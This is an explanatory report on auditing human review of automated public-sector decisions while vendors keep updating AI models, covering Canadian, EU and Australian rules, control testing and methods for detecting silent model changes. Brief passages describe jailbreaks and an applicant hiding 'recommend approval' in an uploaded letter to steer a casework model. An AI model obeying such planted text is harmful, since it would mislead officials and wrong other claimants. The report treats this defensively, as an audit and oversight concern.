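# Auditing human review of automated decisions when vendors keep updating the AI

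## What human-review rules require and what an update can change

Governments use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a permit or a place in care. Many laws and policies have a human-in-the-loop requirement, which allows this only if a person takes part in the decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. To check whether an agency meets this requirement, an auditor has to find out what the reviewers did and whether their review could have caught a wrong result. Officials wrote most of these rules for software that an agency assesses once and then leaves alone, but vendors now update their AI systems often, sometimes without notice.

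An administrative decision is one that a public authority makes under legal powers and that affects a person's rights, benefits or interests, such as refusing a disability payment or granting a building permit. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, lists the points at which a computer can be used in the process. The system may make the decision itself, recommend one to an official, offer commentary on the law, write a summary or preliminary assessment, or match data to establish facts. A caseworker who reads a machine-written summary instead of the file still signs the decision, but the system has already selected which information from the file the caseworker sees.

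Legal responsibility is separate from review. Where an Australian statute lets a system decide, the OPC expects the statute to name an office-holder, usually the minister or the head of the agency, as responsible for the result, though that person may never see the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, states that an agency that hires a vendor keeps the same risks and must also manage the contract. The agency is the deployer, meaning the body that uses the system to make or support decisions.

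### Forms of human review

The phrase "human review" covers arrangements that differ mainly in when the person acts. In the strictest one, a caseworker opens each proposed decision and confirms or changes it before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common label "in the loop" for this. A person "on the loop" watches the system process cases and intervenes in exceptions, which depends on the right cases standing out. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at totals, such as the monthly refusal rate. One manager can supervise a very large system this way, but will learn late about harm to any individual.

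Review can also happen after the decision, when a claimant appeals or complains and an official or tribunal reexamines the case. This is called post-hoc review, a term that also covers court cases and audits. An appeal can correct a wrong refusal, but only for people who object, and often after they have gone without the money for some time.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers review during live operation the most consequential kind because the reviewer can still act before the output reaches anyone (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that it classes as high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight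 to competent, trained staff with enough authority. For the uses that most concern public agencies, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026.

### What an update can change

For an audit, an update is any change that can alter a system's outputs or how people use them. A new model is the obvious case, but a vendor can also change many other parts of a benefits system. The examples below are invented.

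| Part of the system | Example in a benefits office | What the deployer normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine the output) | A retrained model rates irregular earnings as a sign of fraud more often than the old one did | Nothing, unless the vendor announces the change or renames the version |
| Hidden instructions (text that the vendor adds to every request) | A new line limits medical summaries to three sentences, and a claimant's relapse drops out | Usually nothing |
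| Thresholds | The risk score that sends a claim to a caseworker rises from 60 to 75 | A lighter workload, and the setting itself if the agency controls it |
| Data feeds | A payroll feed switches from monthly to weekly pay, and the system counts four payments as four jobs | Changes to the agency's own data, but seldom to data from outside |
| Filters | The system starts to discard handwritten letters before the model processes them | Usually nothing, since the screen has no gap where the letter would be |
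| Interface | The recommendation moves to the top of the screen and the claimant's statement moves behind a tab | The change itself, though staff may think it cosmetic |
| Override function | Changing a result now takes a supervisor's code | The change, once a caseworker tries to disagree |

Caseworkers notice changes to their screens, but they see changes to weights, instructions and filters only as different results. They may be unable to tell why the results differ, a problem known as update opacity. An agency may not even know that it has an AI system to watch. The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for the UK Parliament, notes in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) that ordinary software products now include AI as a background function that users do not always notice. Agencies that rent AI features from a cloud company also leave the updates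 to that company. A pinned version, which is a named version that the vendor promises not to change before retiring it, removes some of the uncertainty about the model but does not prevent changes to the data feeds or the screen.

Small changes in wording and format can change many individual results while barely affecting overall accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The study used eight configurations, which varied features such as the instructions, worked examples and answer format. Accuracy against human coders' labels stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration.

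Some of that disagreement is noise. When Yorke ran the standard configuration five times unchanged, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. Each alternative configuration disagreed with the standard one on between 5.0% and 11.6%. Yorke made the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment and without a pinned version, so the model itself may have changed in between, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any such change. Sorting parliamentary questions is also very different from deciding claims, so the percentages will not carry over. But in deciding claims too, a vendor can truthfully report the same accuracy after an update even though many individual cases are decided differently.

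### Version control, change logs and audit trails

Three kinds of record let an auditor reconstruct a decision, and an agency can easily have one without the others. Suppose an agency refuses a housing benefit claim on 14 March. Version control keeps every version of the system identifiable and, where possible, recoverable, so the auditor can establish that the agency was using release 4.2 that day, and with which model, instructions and settings. A change log lists what changed, when, who changed it and why. The auditor finds in it that on 10 March the vendor lowered the income above which the system recommends refusal. An audit trail records a single decision, including the inputs, the system version, the output, what the reviewer saw and did, and the outcome. The auditor can see from it that the caseworker read the recommendation, did not open the payslips and confirmed the refusal after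 40 seconds.

An auditor who has only the change log knows that the income limit moved but not whom it affected. If the only record is an audit trail without version numbers, the auditor knows that a caseworker agreed with a recommendation but can't tell which version of the system produced it. With a complete archive of versions, the auditor can replay an old case, running it again on the same version to see whether the output is the same, but this doesn't show whether a person looked at the file.

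*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales-forecasting system, warns that to reproduce an earlier version of the service, the operator must keep the model file together with the matching definitions of the input variables, the calibration and the data structures. In a benefits system, the equivalent package would include the hidden instructions, thresholds and filters.

Rented language models add a further obstacle because the provider can withdraw them. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a paper on AI in investment management, notes that nobody can exactly reproduce a recommendation once the model behind it is gone. Its remedies include pinning a model version for each review cycle and archiving the exact prompts, outputs and model identifiers behind every decision. An archived output is no substitute for rerunning the model, but it preserves what the system gave the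 reviewer. Evidence can also be lost for more ordinary reasons. Yorke originally ran 17 configurations, but the raw outputs were lost with the cloud environment that held them, leaving usable labels and scores for only eight.

### How auditors test a control

Auditors call a safeguard a control, and their method for testing controls predates AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, sets out three levels of assessment in *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*. That document cites the 2018 edition of the US auditing standards, which GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) has since replaced.

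- Design: would the control achieve its objective if everyone followed it?
- Implementation: does the control exist, and has the agency put it into operation?
- Operating effectiveness: did people apply it at the relevant times during the period, how consistently, and who applied it?

The order matters because a control with a faulty design will fail even if staff follow the procedure perfectly. Loring and Baptista (2026), two lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, apply the same analysis to AI policies in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*. They distinguish between the control that a policy states, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. They add that records are not the control, because an agency can thoroughly document a useless procedure.

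An auditor examining the design of the rule "a caseworker reviews every refusal" would first ask what counts as a refusal. The system may also reduce payments, or close claims because a document is missing. If the workflow does not label those outcomes as refusals, no caseworker sees them, even though the label makes no difference to the claimant. "Reviews" could mean weighing the evidence afresh, or reading a recommendation and agreeing with it. The rule also does not specify whether the review comes before the letter goes out, how long the caseworker has, or whether the caseworker may reject the recommendation.

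To assess implementation, the auditor examines the live system instead of the policy. The auditor checks whether the software holds each refusal letter until a caseworker acts or sends it anyway after two days, and whether caseworkers' accounts let them change a result. An agency can fail at this stage by writing a sound policy but never telling the offices that have to follow it. GAO gives a similar example.

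Many human-review rules fail in operation. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Client advisers had the authority to override the category. According to the EDPS, however, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The managers' bans were a failure of operation in GAO's sense because they left advisers without the authority to perform the control, while the missing guidelines were a design flaw.

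As evidence of human review, a log with a name and a time beside each refusal shows only that somebody clicked. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests that they record and analyse every override, sample a set share of decision logs (10%, for instance) covering favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and periodically test how staff decide without the system. It also suggests planting known errors and measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

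Planted errors are probably the most informative of these. An auditor cannot tell from a 1% override rate alone whether the system is nearly always right or staff rarely disagree with it, even when it is wrong. With a planted error, the auditor already knows the right answer. The auditor should also set the pass mark before the test. GAO criticised the enforcement division of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, for not always using specific, measurable standards when testing whether its supervisory controls were operating effectively.

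### Evidence from one version, decisions from the next

All of this evidence comes from people working with a particular version of a system. Suppose that in spring an auditor plants 100 wrong refusals and the caseworkers catch 85. In July the vendor replaces the model. The old model tended to misread dates, and the staff had learned to check them. The new one gets the dates right but sometimes cites the wrong rule in fluent prose. The policy, workflow and staff have not changed, but nobody knows whether the caseworkers would still catch 85.

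The EDPS checklist therefore asks institutions to re-evaluate their oversight procedure whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) similarly turns the AI Act's documentation duties into a list for developers, including how they reassess and re-document oversight when the model, data or interface changes. Auditors' guidance has moved in this direction too. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the 2025 US standards for internal control call for a documented process for assessing changes, so that agencies can adapt their controls quickly. The NAO and five other national audit offices have produced a catalogue for auditing government AI that treats change control as a separate audit area from live operation.

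Yorke also tested a review rule that sent any label with a score below 0.99 to a hypothetical human reviewer. The results show how an unchanged rule can stop working. Under the standard configuration, the rule sent 36.0% of the labels to the reviewer, including a disproportionate share of the errors. The remaining labels matched the human coding 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the full set. When the instructions told the model to reason step by step before answering, the same rule sent only 0.9% of the labels, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% compared with 68.5%). Across all eight configurations, the share sent to the reviewer ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In an office with 1,000 cases a week, that would range from 9 to 410 cases for human review.

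Part of the collapse may be an artefact of Yorke's procedure, which took the score from one position in the output. When the reasoning came first, that position could fall before the final answer. No real reviewers took part. But an agency could have the same fault if its vendor changed the output format and left the scoring procedure alone. The agency would still be promising, in the same policy wording, that a person reviews uncertain cases.

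An annual audit that pools cases from before and after a July update could pass a control that stopped working halfway through the year. The auditor can avoid this by sampling each version's decisions separately, if each decision's record includes the version that produced it.

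## Canada's directive: a rule that expects software to be delivered and kept

An auditor can sample each version's decisions separately only if the agency can identify its old versions, and can replay a case only with the old software. Canada's federal government made keeping that software a rule in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The Treasury Board is the committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for federal departments, and the Secretariat is its staff. The directive's 2023 edition required departments using proprietary software to make sure that the vendor delivered every released version, and to keep them all. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, so the 2023 wording is no longer in force.

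The directive binds departments, not vendors, so a vendor has to give the department old versions of its software only if the contract says so. One senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for meeting the directive's requirements.

The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated the day of the 2025 amendment. The Canada Revenue Agency is not covered because of its own statute. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, as long as the system gave the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary. It does not apply to software that enforces a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying that rule takes no judgment. An update can change whether the directive applies to a system. A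 tool that checks forms for empty fields is clerical and therefore not covered, but the directive applies once the vendor adds a summary of the applicant's circumstances for the officer to use.

### From the questionnaire to the decision letter

Departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about a system's risks and 41 about how the department will reduce them. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, they fill it in at the start of the design phase and again just before launch to check that the answers match what the team built. They publish the second set of answers.

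The risk answers can add up to 169 points, of which 55 concern data and 52 concern the impact on people. The mitigation answers can add up to 75. A department that earns at least 60 mitigation points (80%) deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. The score ranges below are from the 2025 guidance, and the other columns show what the 2023 text required at each level.

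| Impact level | Score | Peer review before launch (2023) | Final decision (2023) | Approval to operate (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

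The 2025 guidance confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department also has 61 mitigation points, a deduction lowers the score to 48% and puts the system at Level II, where the 2023 text did not require a human to make the decision. Some of those mitigation points are for audit trails and other procedural safeguards. If an update breaks the audit trail and the mitigation score falls to 59, the system loses the deduction and returns to Level III, but only after the department redoes the questionnaire.

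Oddly, a department that does not know the answer to a question is also instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for a mitigation question, where the department gets little or no credit, but for a risk question it makes the system look safer than the department knows it to be. A department that rents a model may well be unable to explain how the model reaches its outputs. However, the whole section on the algorithm is worth only 15 points, about 9% of the total, so missing answers there would change the level only for a system near a boundary.

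At Levels II to IV, the department then has outside experts peer review the system, and it publishes their review, or a plain summary of it, before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists earlier work on the system, a shared institutional affiliation and payment for the review as possible conflicts of interest, and leaves vetting the reviewers to the department. The published review covers the launch version, and the 2023 text did not expressly call for another after an update.

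The 2023 text was brief about the human decision-maker. At Levels III and IV, it required "specific human intervention points" and a final decision by a human. An officer who confirmed every recommendation without opening the file would arguably have met these requirements. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposals for the amendment, contains requirements that an auditor could test more easily. Humans would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them. Even at Levels I and II, humans would take part in quality assurance and have the power to override.

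After the decision, the client receives an explanation and information about how to challenge it. The 2023 text required only a published, general explanation at Level I, but from Level II upward, anyone refused a benefit or service had to receive an individual explanation. The 2024 draft added that the explanation should cover how officers used the system's output, which would help a claimant who suspects that nobody read the file. The draft did not list the system version among the explanation's contents, so a claimant who appeals after an update would have to ask for it. The version may matter to the appeal because, as Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, a survey of Canadian guidelines and case law by practising lawyers, concludes, whether AI made a decision unfair or unreasonable depends on the circumstances of the case.

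### Keeping a model that never leaves the vendor

The 2023 clause on proprietary software required the vendor to deliver all released versions to the department, which had to safeguard them. The government kept the right to access and test the system, including every released version, when an audit, investigation or court case made this necessary, and it could authorise outside parties to do the testing. This is demanding but feasible for software that arrives as a file and runs on the department's own machines, because the department can store each release and an auditor can install an old one and replay a case.

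A hosted language model runs on the vendor's servers, and the department sends it text and receives text back. The clause covered all proprietary components "used for" the system, which surely include a model that writes the recommendation. The vendor could argue that it has provided access to the model but never released it. On that reading, the department would be keeping copies of everything except the part most likely to affect the result.

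A department could meet the clause in full by choosing a model whose weights it can download and running it on servers it controls. If it also stored the instructions, filters and settings, it would have a complete copy and would decide for itself when to update. It would have to pay for hardware and staff, and might have to accept a less capable model.

As a compromise, the vendor could deposit each version in escrow with a neutral third party, who would release it for an audit or a lawsuit. The department would not hold the software itself, but escrow would serve the same purpose if the deposit included everything needed to run the model. Vendors of the most valuable models would probably resist even this. A pinned version with a contractual right to test is easier to obtain, and it satisfies the testing part of the clause until the vendor retires the model. A refused applicant whose case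 reaches court after that has only the prompts and outputs the department saved.

A department that can't comply can ask the Government of Canada's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception. The request must name the requirement and explain why the department can't meet it, and both the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to the board. For a system that came under the 2023 clause, an auditor should find either the old versions or an approved exception on file.

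### What changed in June 2025

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed replacing the delivery clause with a shorter duty to obtain and safeguard all released versions of software components. The stated reason was to extend the duty to software that the government writes itself. The new wording would no longer mention delivery by a vendor, but the right to access and test proprietary systems would stay.

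They also proposed that departments document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use the records to find and correct problems. This may be the most useful proposal for auditing human review. A department that records overrides can compare override rates before and after an update, and a sudden fall from 6% to 1%, for example, would at least prompt someone to ask why.

The public summaries of the final amendment are too general to show what happened to either proposal. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* mentions more transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. *Policy Summer Reading List*, from the advertising trade body IAB Canada, lists "recourse and documentation requirements" without saying what departments must document. The October 2025 guidance on the impact assessment is more helpful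 because it cites the amended directive by clause number.

| 2024 proposal | Evidence that it took effect |
|---|---|
| Keep the right to access and test proprietary systems, renumbered 6.2.6 | Confirmed in substance: the guidance cites 6.2.6 on a department's ability to access and test such systems |
| Approve the impact assessment as well as reviewing and updating it | Confirmed, in clause 6.1.3 |
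| Add a second reporting clause, 6.5.2, with a summary of compliance | The clause exists, but the guidance does not describe its contents |
| Obtain and keep all released versions of all software, in a new 6.2.5 | Likely: the access clause moved to 6.2.6, as it would if the new 6.2.5 came before it |
| Document human overrides, in a new 6.3.3 | Uncertain |

The clause numbers also hint that the amended directive may include the proposed clause on overrides. The duty to analyse effects on different groups of people, known as Gender-based Analysis Plus, was clause 6.3.6 in 2023. The proposed clause would have moved it to 6.3.7, but it is 6.3.8 in the amended directive, so at least two clauses seem to have been added before it. One could well be the clause on overrides, but the numbering also shows that the final text differs from the draft. An auditor can rely on the right to test, but should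 check the wording in force before reporting a breach of a duty to keep versions or to record overrides.

According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting a US framework for AI risk to Canadian rules, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The proposal also puts the number of institutions covered at about 400, roughly four times the official figure, so its deadline needs checking. If the date is correct, an audit of decisions from 2025 and 2026 may have to apply different requirements to the same system before and after it.

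### Which updates need a new assessment

The scope guide lists which changes to a system are significant and which are not. Upgrading the system's analytical capabilities or functioning, changing the population of clients, and using the system for another service are significant. Regular maintenance, security patches and moving the system unchanged to a new host are not. Retraining is also not significant, provided that it "does not significantly impact the analytical capabilities or functioning" of the system. Formally, the lists determine when a system from before April 2020 comes under the directive, but the Government of Canada uses the same idea of significant modification for newer systems. After such a change, the department must verify that the system complies, which in practice means a new impact assessment and perhaps new privacy, security and legal reviews.

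The guide also describes a significant change more broadly, as a change to scope or functionality that "could impact the decision". Three hypothetical updates to a system that helps officers with visa applications show how much these tests can differ.

The vendor first issues a security patch. Security patches are on the exempt list, which makes sense for most of them. But suppose this one uses a stricter filter to stop applicants from hiding instructions to the model in their documents, and the filter also drops pages from some genuine letters. The officer then sees less of the evidence, so the update could affect a decision even though it is exempt. The department would find out only by running a fixed set of old applications through the system before and after the patch.

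Some months later the vendor retrains the model that sorts applications into routine and complex. Of 10,000 applications, the old and new models each mark 4,000 as routine, but 600 applications have left the routine group and 600 others have joined it. The totals are the same even though 1,200 applications, or 12%, are now sorted differently, which is the pattern that Yorke found. The guide does not specify whether to measure change by the totals or by the number of changed cases. The number of changed cases seems better, because the directive exists to protect individual clients.

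Finally, the vendor replaces the language model that writes summaries for officers. Even if the vendor calls this a routine version upgrade and the task, screen and contract stay the same, it looks like an upgrade to "analytical capabilities or functioning", and a department should treat it as one. The new assessment may not reveal much, because the clients, the personal data, the type of decision and the appeal process have not changed. Most of the 106 answers would be the same, and the impact level probably would be too. The questionnaire mainly measures what is at stake and which safeguards the department has promised. The department would have to test the officers, for example with planted errors, to learn whether they can catch the new model's mistakes.

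The department decides which updates are "significant". The assistant deputy minister is responsible for reviewing the impact assessment, and the Secretariat offers advice, but the guide sets no numerical threshold and describes its lists as incomplete. It also doesn't require a department to record why it considered an update insignificant. The EU, by comparison, defines "substantial modification" in legislation. The vendor often knows most about a change and has a commercial reason to call it minor, and the department cannot judge updates it doesn't know about. An auditor should therefore ask for the department's reasoning on every update in the vendor's change log, including those that led to no new assessment.

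### What an assessment can record about visa triage

*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) uses Canada's algorithmic visa triage system, which sorts applications before an officer decides them, as a case study of institutional accountability. The scope guide lists sorting by "machine-defined criteria" among the activities the directive covers, and eligibility and admissibility for entry to Canada among the decisions. A department that launches a triage tool under the directive therefore has to publish an impact assessment, which gives an auditor a first set of facts about the tool.

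The assessment identifies who developed and configured the system and what it could do on a particular date. It shows how the system changed over time only if the department updates it and the auditor can still find the earlier editions. The auditor would also need a change log to identify any releases between editions.

The questions about retraining could miss a vendor's updates. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks whether the algorithm "will learn and evolve as it is used". A department could truthfully answer no for a hosted model that learns nothing from visa applications, even if the vendor replaced it every three months. In 2024 officials proposed also asking whether "your team" will regularly retrain the model or review the rules. A department could truthfully answer no again, since the vendor does the retraining. Asking whether anyone will change the model, and how the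 department would learn of the changes, would cover the vendor's updates.

A department preparing the assessment has to work out how the system will assist or replace an officer's judgment. The section on procedural fairness covers audit trails and recourse. These answers describe how the review is designed but not how officers carry it out.

Triage also exposes a weakness in any rule about final decisions. Suppose the tool sends some applications to a fast queue, where officers spend five minutes on each, and others to a slow queue for close examination. An officer decides every case in both. If a retrained model moves applicants from one country into the slow queue, they will wait longer and face more questions, and more of them may be refused. The department would still meet the requirement for a human decision. To detect the change, an auditor would have to compare who went into each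 queue under each version of the model.

### Evidence of compliance

There is little public evidence on how well departments follow the directive. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and one aim of its 2024 review was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that earlier verification was inadequate. The Secretariat proposed that the responsible official approve a summary of how each system meets the requirements, and that it publish an annual overview itself. But departments would submit the summary before launch, so it could not cover later updates. The directive has long required departments to publish information on their systems' effectiveness. During the consultation that ended in January 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page still listed guidance on that duty as forthcoming.

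*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), an early independent study, examines the federal AI Register, the government's public list of systems that departments are developing or using. The study describes the impact assessment as mainly an advance check and the register as a means of disclosure. The study is not a compliance audit, and neither the register nor published questionnaires can show whether a department kept old versions of its systems. An auditor could test that with little effort by picking a refusal from two years ago and asking the department to rerun the case on the version that produced it.

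## Hosted language models: detecting a change behind the same name

An agency that rents a language model can replay an old case only while the vendor still runs the model that produced the original output. The agency's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests from one program to another. Each request contains the text to process and a model name, and the vendor decides which model that name refers to on a given day.

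Vendors deliberately change the model behind some names. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT. The company switched it to a newer model on 24 November 2026 and plans to keep updating it. A pinned version usually has a date in its name, as in "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".

The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change, though. Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5" has no date but was a shorter name for the dated version. In June 2025, Google redirected two preview names that did contain dates to the newer "gemini-2.5-pro". An auditor needs the vendor's documentation from the day of the decision to find out what a name in an agency's log referred to. Vendors edit these pages in place, so the agency should save copies.

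### Notice and retirement at three vendors

The table compares the rules in OpenAI's November 2026 deprecation policy, the December 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google's 2026 documentation for its Gemini API.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before retiring a production model | Six months, or three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less | 60 days | Advance notice of unspecified length |
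| Preview models and moving names | Previews may get as little as two weeks | No separate rule | Two weeks |
| Requests after retirement | Fail on the standard service, though some customers may be able to pay for continued access | Fail; Anthropic keeps the weights but does not serve them | Fail for some models, go to a newer model for others |

OpenAI can give less notice than an agency would expect from the policy. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although neither model is like the specialised variants the policy gives as examples. After that period, nobody will be able to repeat Yorke's experiment with GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard service.

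Anthropic has shortened its notice period for retiring models, which was at least six months in an earlier edition of its *Model Deprecations* page. On 30 September 2026 the company announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it retired the model on 30 November. If a refused claimant's appeal takes four months to reach a tribunal, the vendor could announce the model's retirement after the agency's decision and withdraw the model before the hearing.

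Google's names have been the least stable of the three. In July 2026 its documentation used "gemini-3.5-flash" as the example of a stable name, the kind that "usually" doesn't change. On 8 October, Google recorded in its change log that requests for that name now went to gemini-3.6-flash. The original model was less than five months old, and the log has no earlier entry announcing the switch, although customers may have received an email. Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash on the same day, eight weeks after releasing it.

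An agency can test the recommended replacement in advance and still be moved to a different model. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* recommended gemini-3.1-pro-preview as the successor to gemini-2.5-pro. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, Google has instead sent gemini-2.5-pro requests to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December, after about four weeks' notice. Published shutdown dates can also be unreliable. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, several users reported that their requests had failed before the listed date of 16 October 2026. Nobody in the thread established why.

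For an auditor, a failed request is better than a redirected one. A failure stops the work and leaves an error in the log, so the agency has to choose a new model and can date the change. After a redirect, caseworkers keep receiving recommendations, and the agency's log may still show the old model name. The agency should therefore record both the model name it sends with each request and the name the vendor returns, if there is one.

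What happens when a model is retired also depends on where the agency buys access. According to Google's *model versions* in May 2026, a request for a retired model on Google's separate cloud service typically produces an error. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. Two agencies that use the same model through different sellers could lose access to it on different days.

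Agencies can lose other parts of the record. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for a feature that let customers store reusable prompts on its servers. An agency that kept the only copy of its prompts there would lose part of what it needs to explain past decisions.

### Why vendors keep updating

Agencies have good reasons to want updates. People keep finding new "jailbreaks", wordings that make a model ignore its instructions, and vendors respond by changing the model. If an applicant hides the sentence "recommend approval" in an uploaded letter, the agency will want a fix quickly. Vendors also correct ordinary faults. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded answers from its Claude models and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody detected them for weeks. Repairing them changed the outputs again, for the better.

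Cost matters as well. Google priced Gemini 3.6 Flash lower than 3.5 Flash and made it less wordy, which developers had complained about. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. An agency that insisted on a frozen model for five years would have to pay for that capacity, if a vendor agreed to provide it, and its claimants would still be subject to errors that the vendor had fixed in later models.

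Each update adds to the auditor's work. Suppose an auditor needs to read 200 decisions to judge how well caseworkers review the output of one version. If the vendor releases six versions in a year, the auditor has to read 1,200 decisions and run six rounds of planted errors. The auditor can reduce this work by concentrating the sample on changes that seem likely to affect decisions, but must know when the changes happened.

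### Evidence of change under one name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models and found large differences. Part of the result came from changed behavior rather than lost ability, although many readers concluded that the models were getting worse. For example, the later GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed a test of whether it ran exactly as delivered, even where the program itself was sound. An agency might still care about such a change, because a new format can break software that reads the answer, as may have happened with Yorke's scores.

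The study also did not catch a vendor changing a model in secret. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the versions the study compared were openly different.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) looked for undisclosed differences in hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies rent out these models, and they can save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantisation. The researchers compared answers from the rented models with answers from Meta's own weights. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (each is one company's offering of one model) and found that 11 gave detectably different answers. Some endpoints were further from the original than a different language model would have been. Each test cost less than a dollar.

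These results show a difference from the published model at one moment, not a change over time. The same test can detect a change over time if the auditor uses the vendor's earlier answers as the reference. For closed models such as GPT or Claude, earlier answers are the only reference an outsider can have, so an agency that didn't collect any before the update can't run the test afterwards.

Before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues found that about 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 companies for more than four months and recorded these numbers for the first token of each answer. They identified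 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months.

All but three of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights. The researchers found none across 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, which suggests that its versions were stable on this test, but they found one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They could not confirm any of the suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier ones, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that replied, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

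*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not need the probabilities. It searches for short inputs to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. A tiny change in the weights can then make the model choose the same word nearly every time. The researchers queried 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model on 29 January 2026. At that rate, each endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. But the researchers had selected cheap endpoints, and the period was short, so the figure is weak evidence about the vendors that a benefits agency would normally use.

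The risk is probably highest where a reseller stands between the agency and the vendor. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers. One sold models as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 that the test flagged as different from the official versions on both mathematics and science questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a cheaper test for resellers, with a benchmark of 16 models from 10 families. The benchmark includes mixed routing, in which a reseller sends only some requests to the wrong model. Few public agencies would knowingly buy from an unofficial reseller, but an agency that buys finished casework software may never have asked where its supplier gets the model.

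### A worked test

An auditor can test for a change with a fixed set of cases and some arithmetic. The example below is invented and much too small for real use, but the method is the same for a larger set.

An agency keeps three test claims. In March it submits each claim to the system four times and records whether the system recommends refusal. It repeats the test in July.

| Test claim | Refusals in March (of 4) | Refusals in July (of 4) | Difference in share |
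|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The distance between the two sets of answers is the average difference:

D = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

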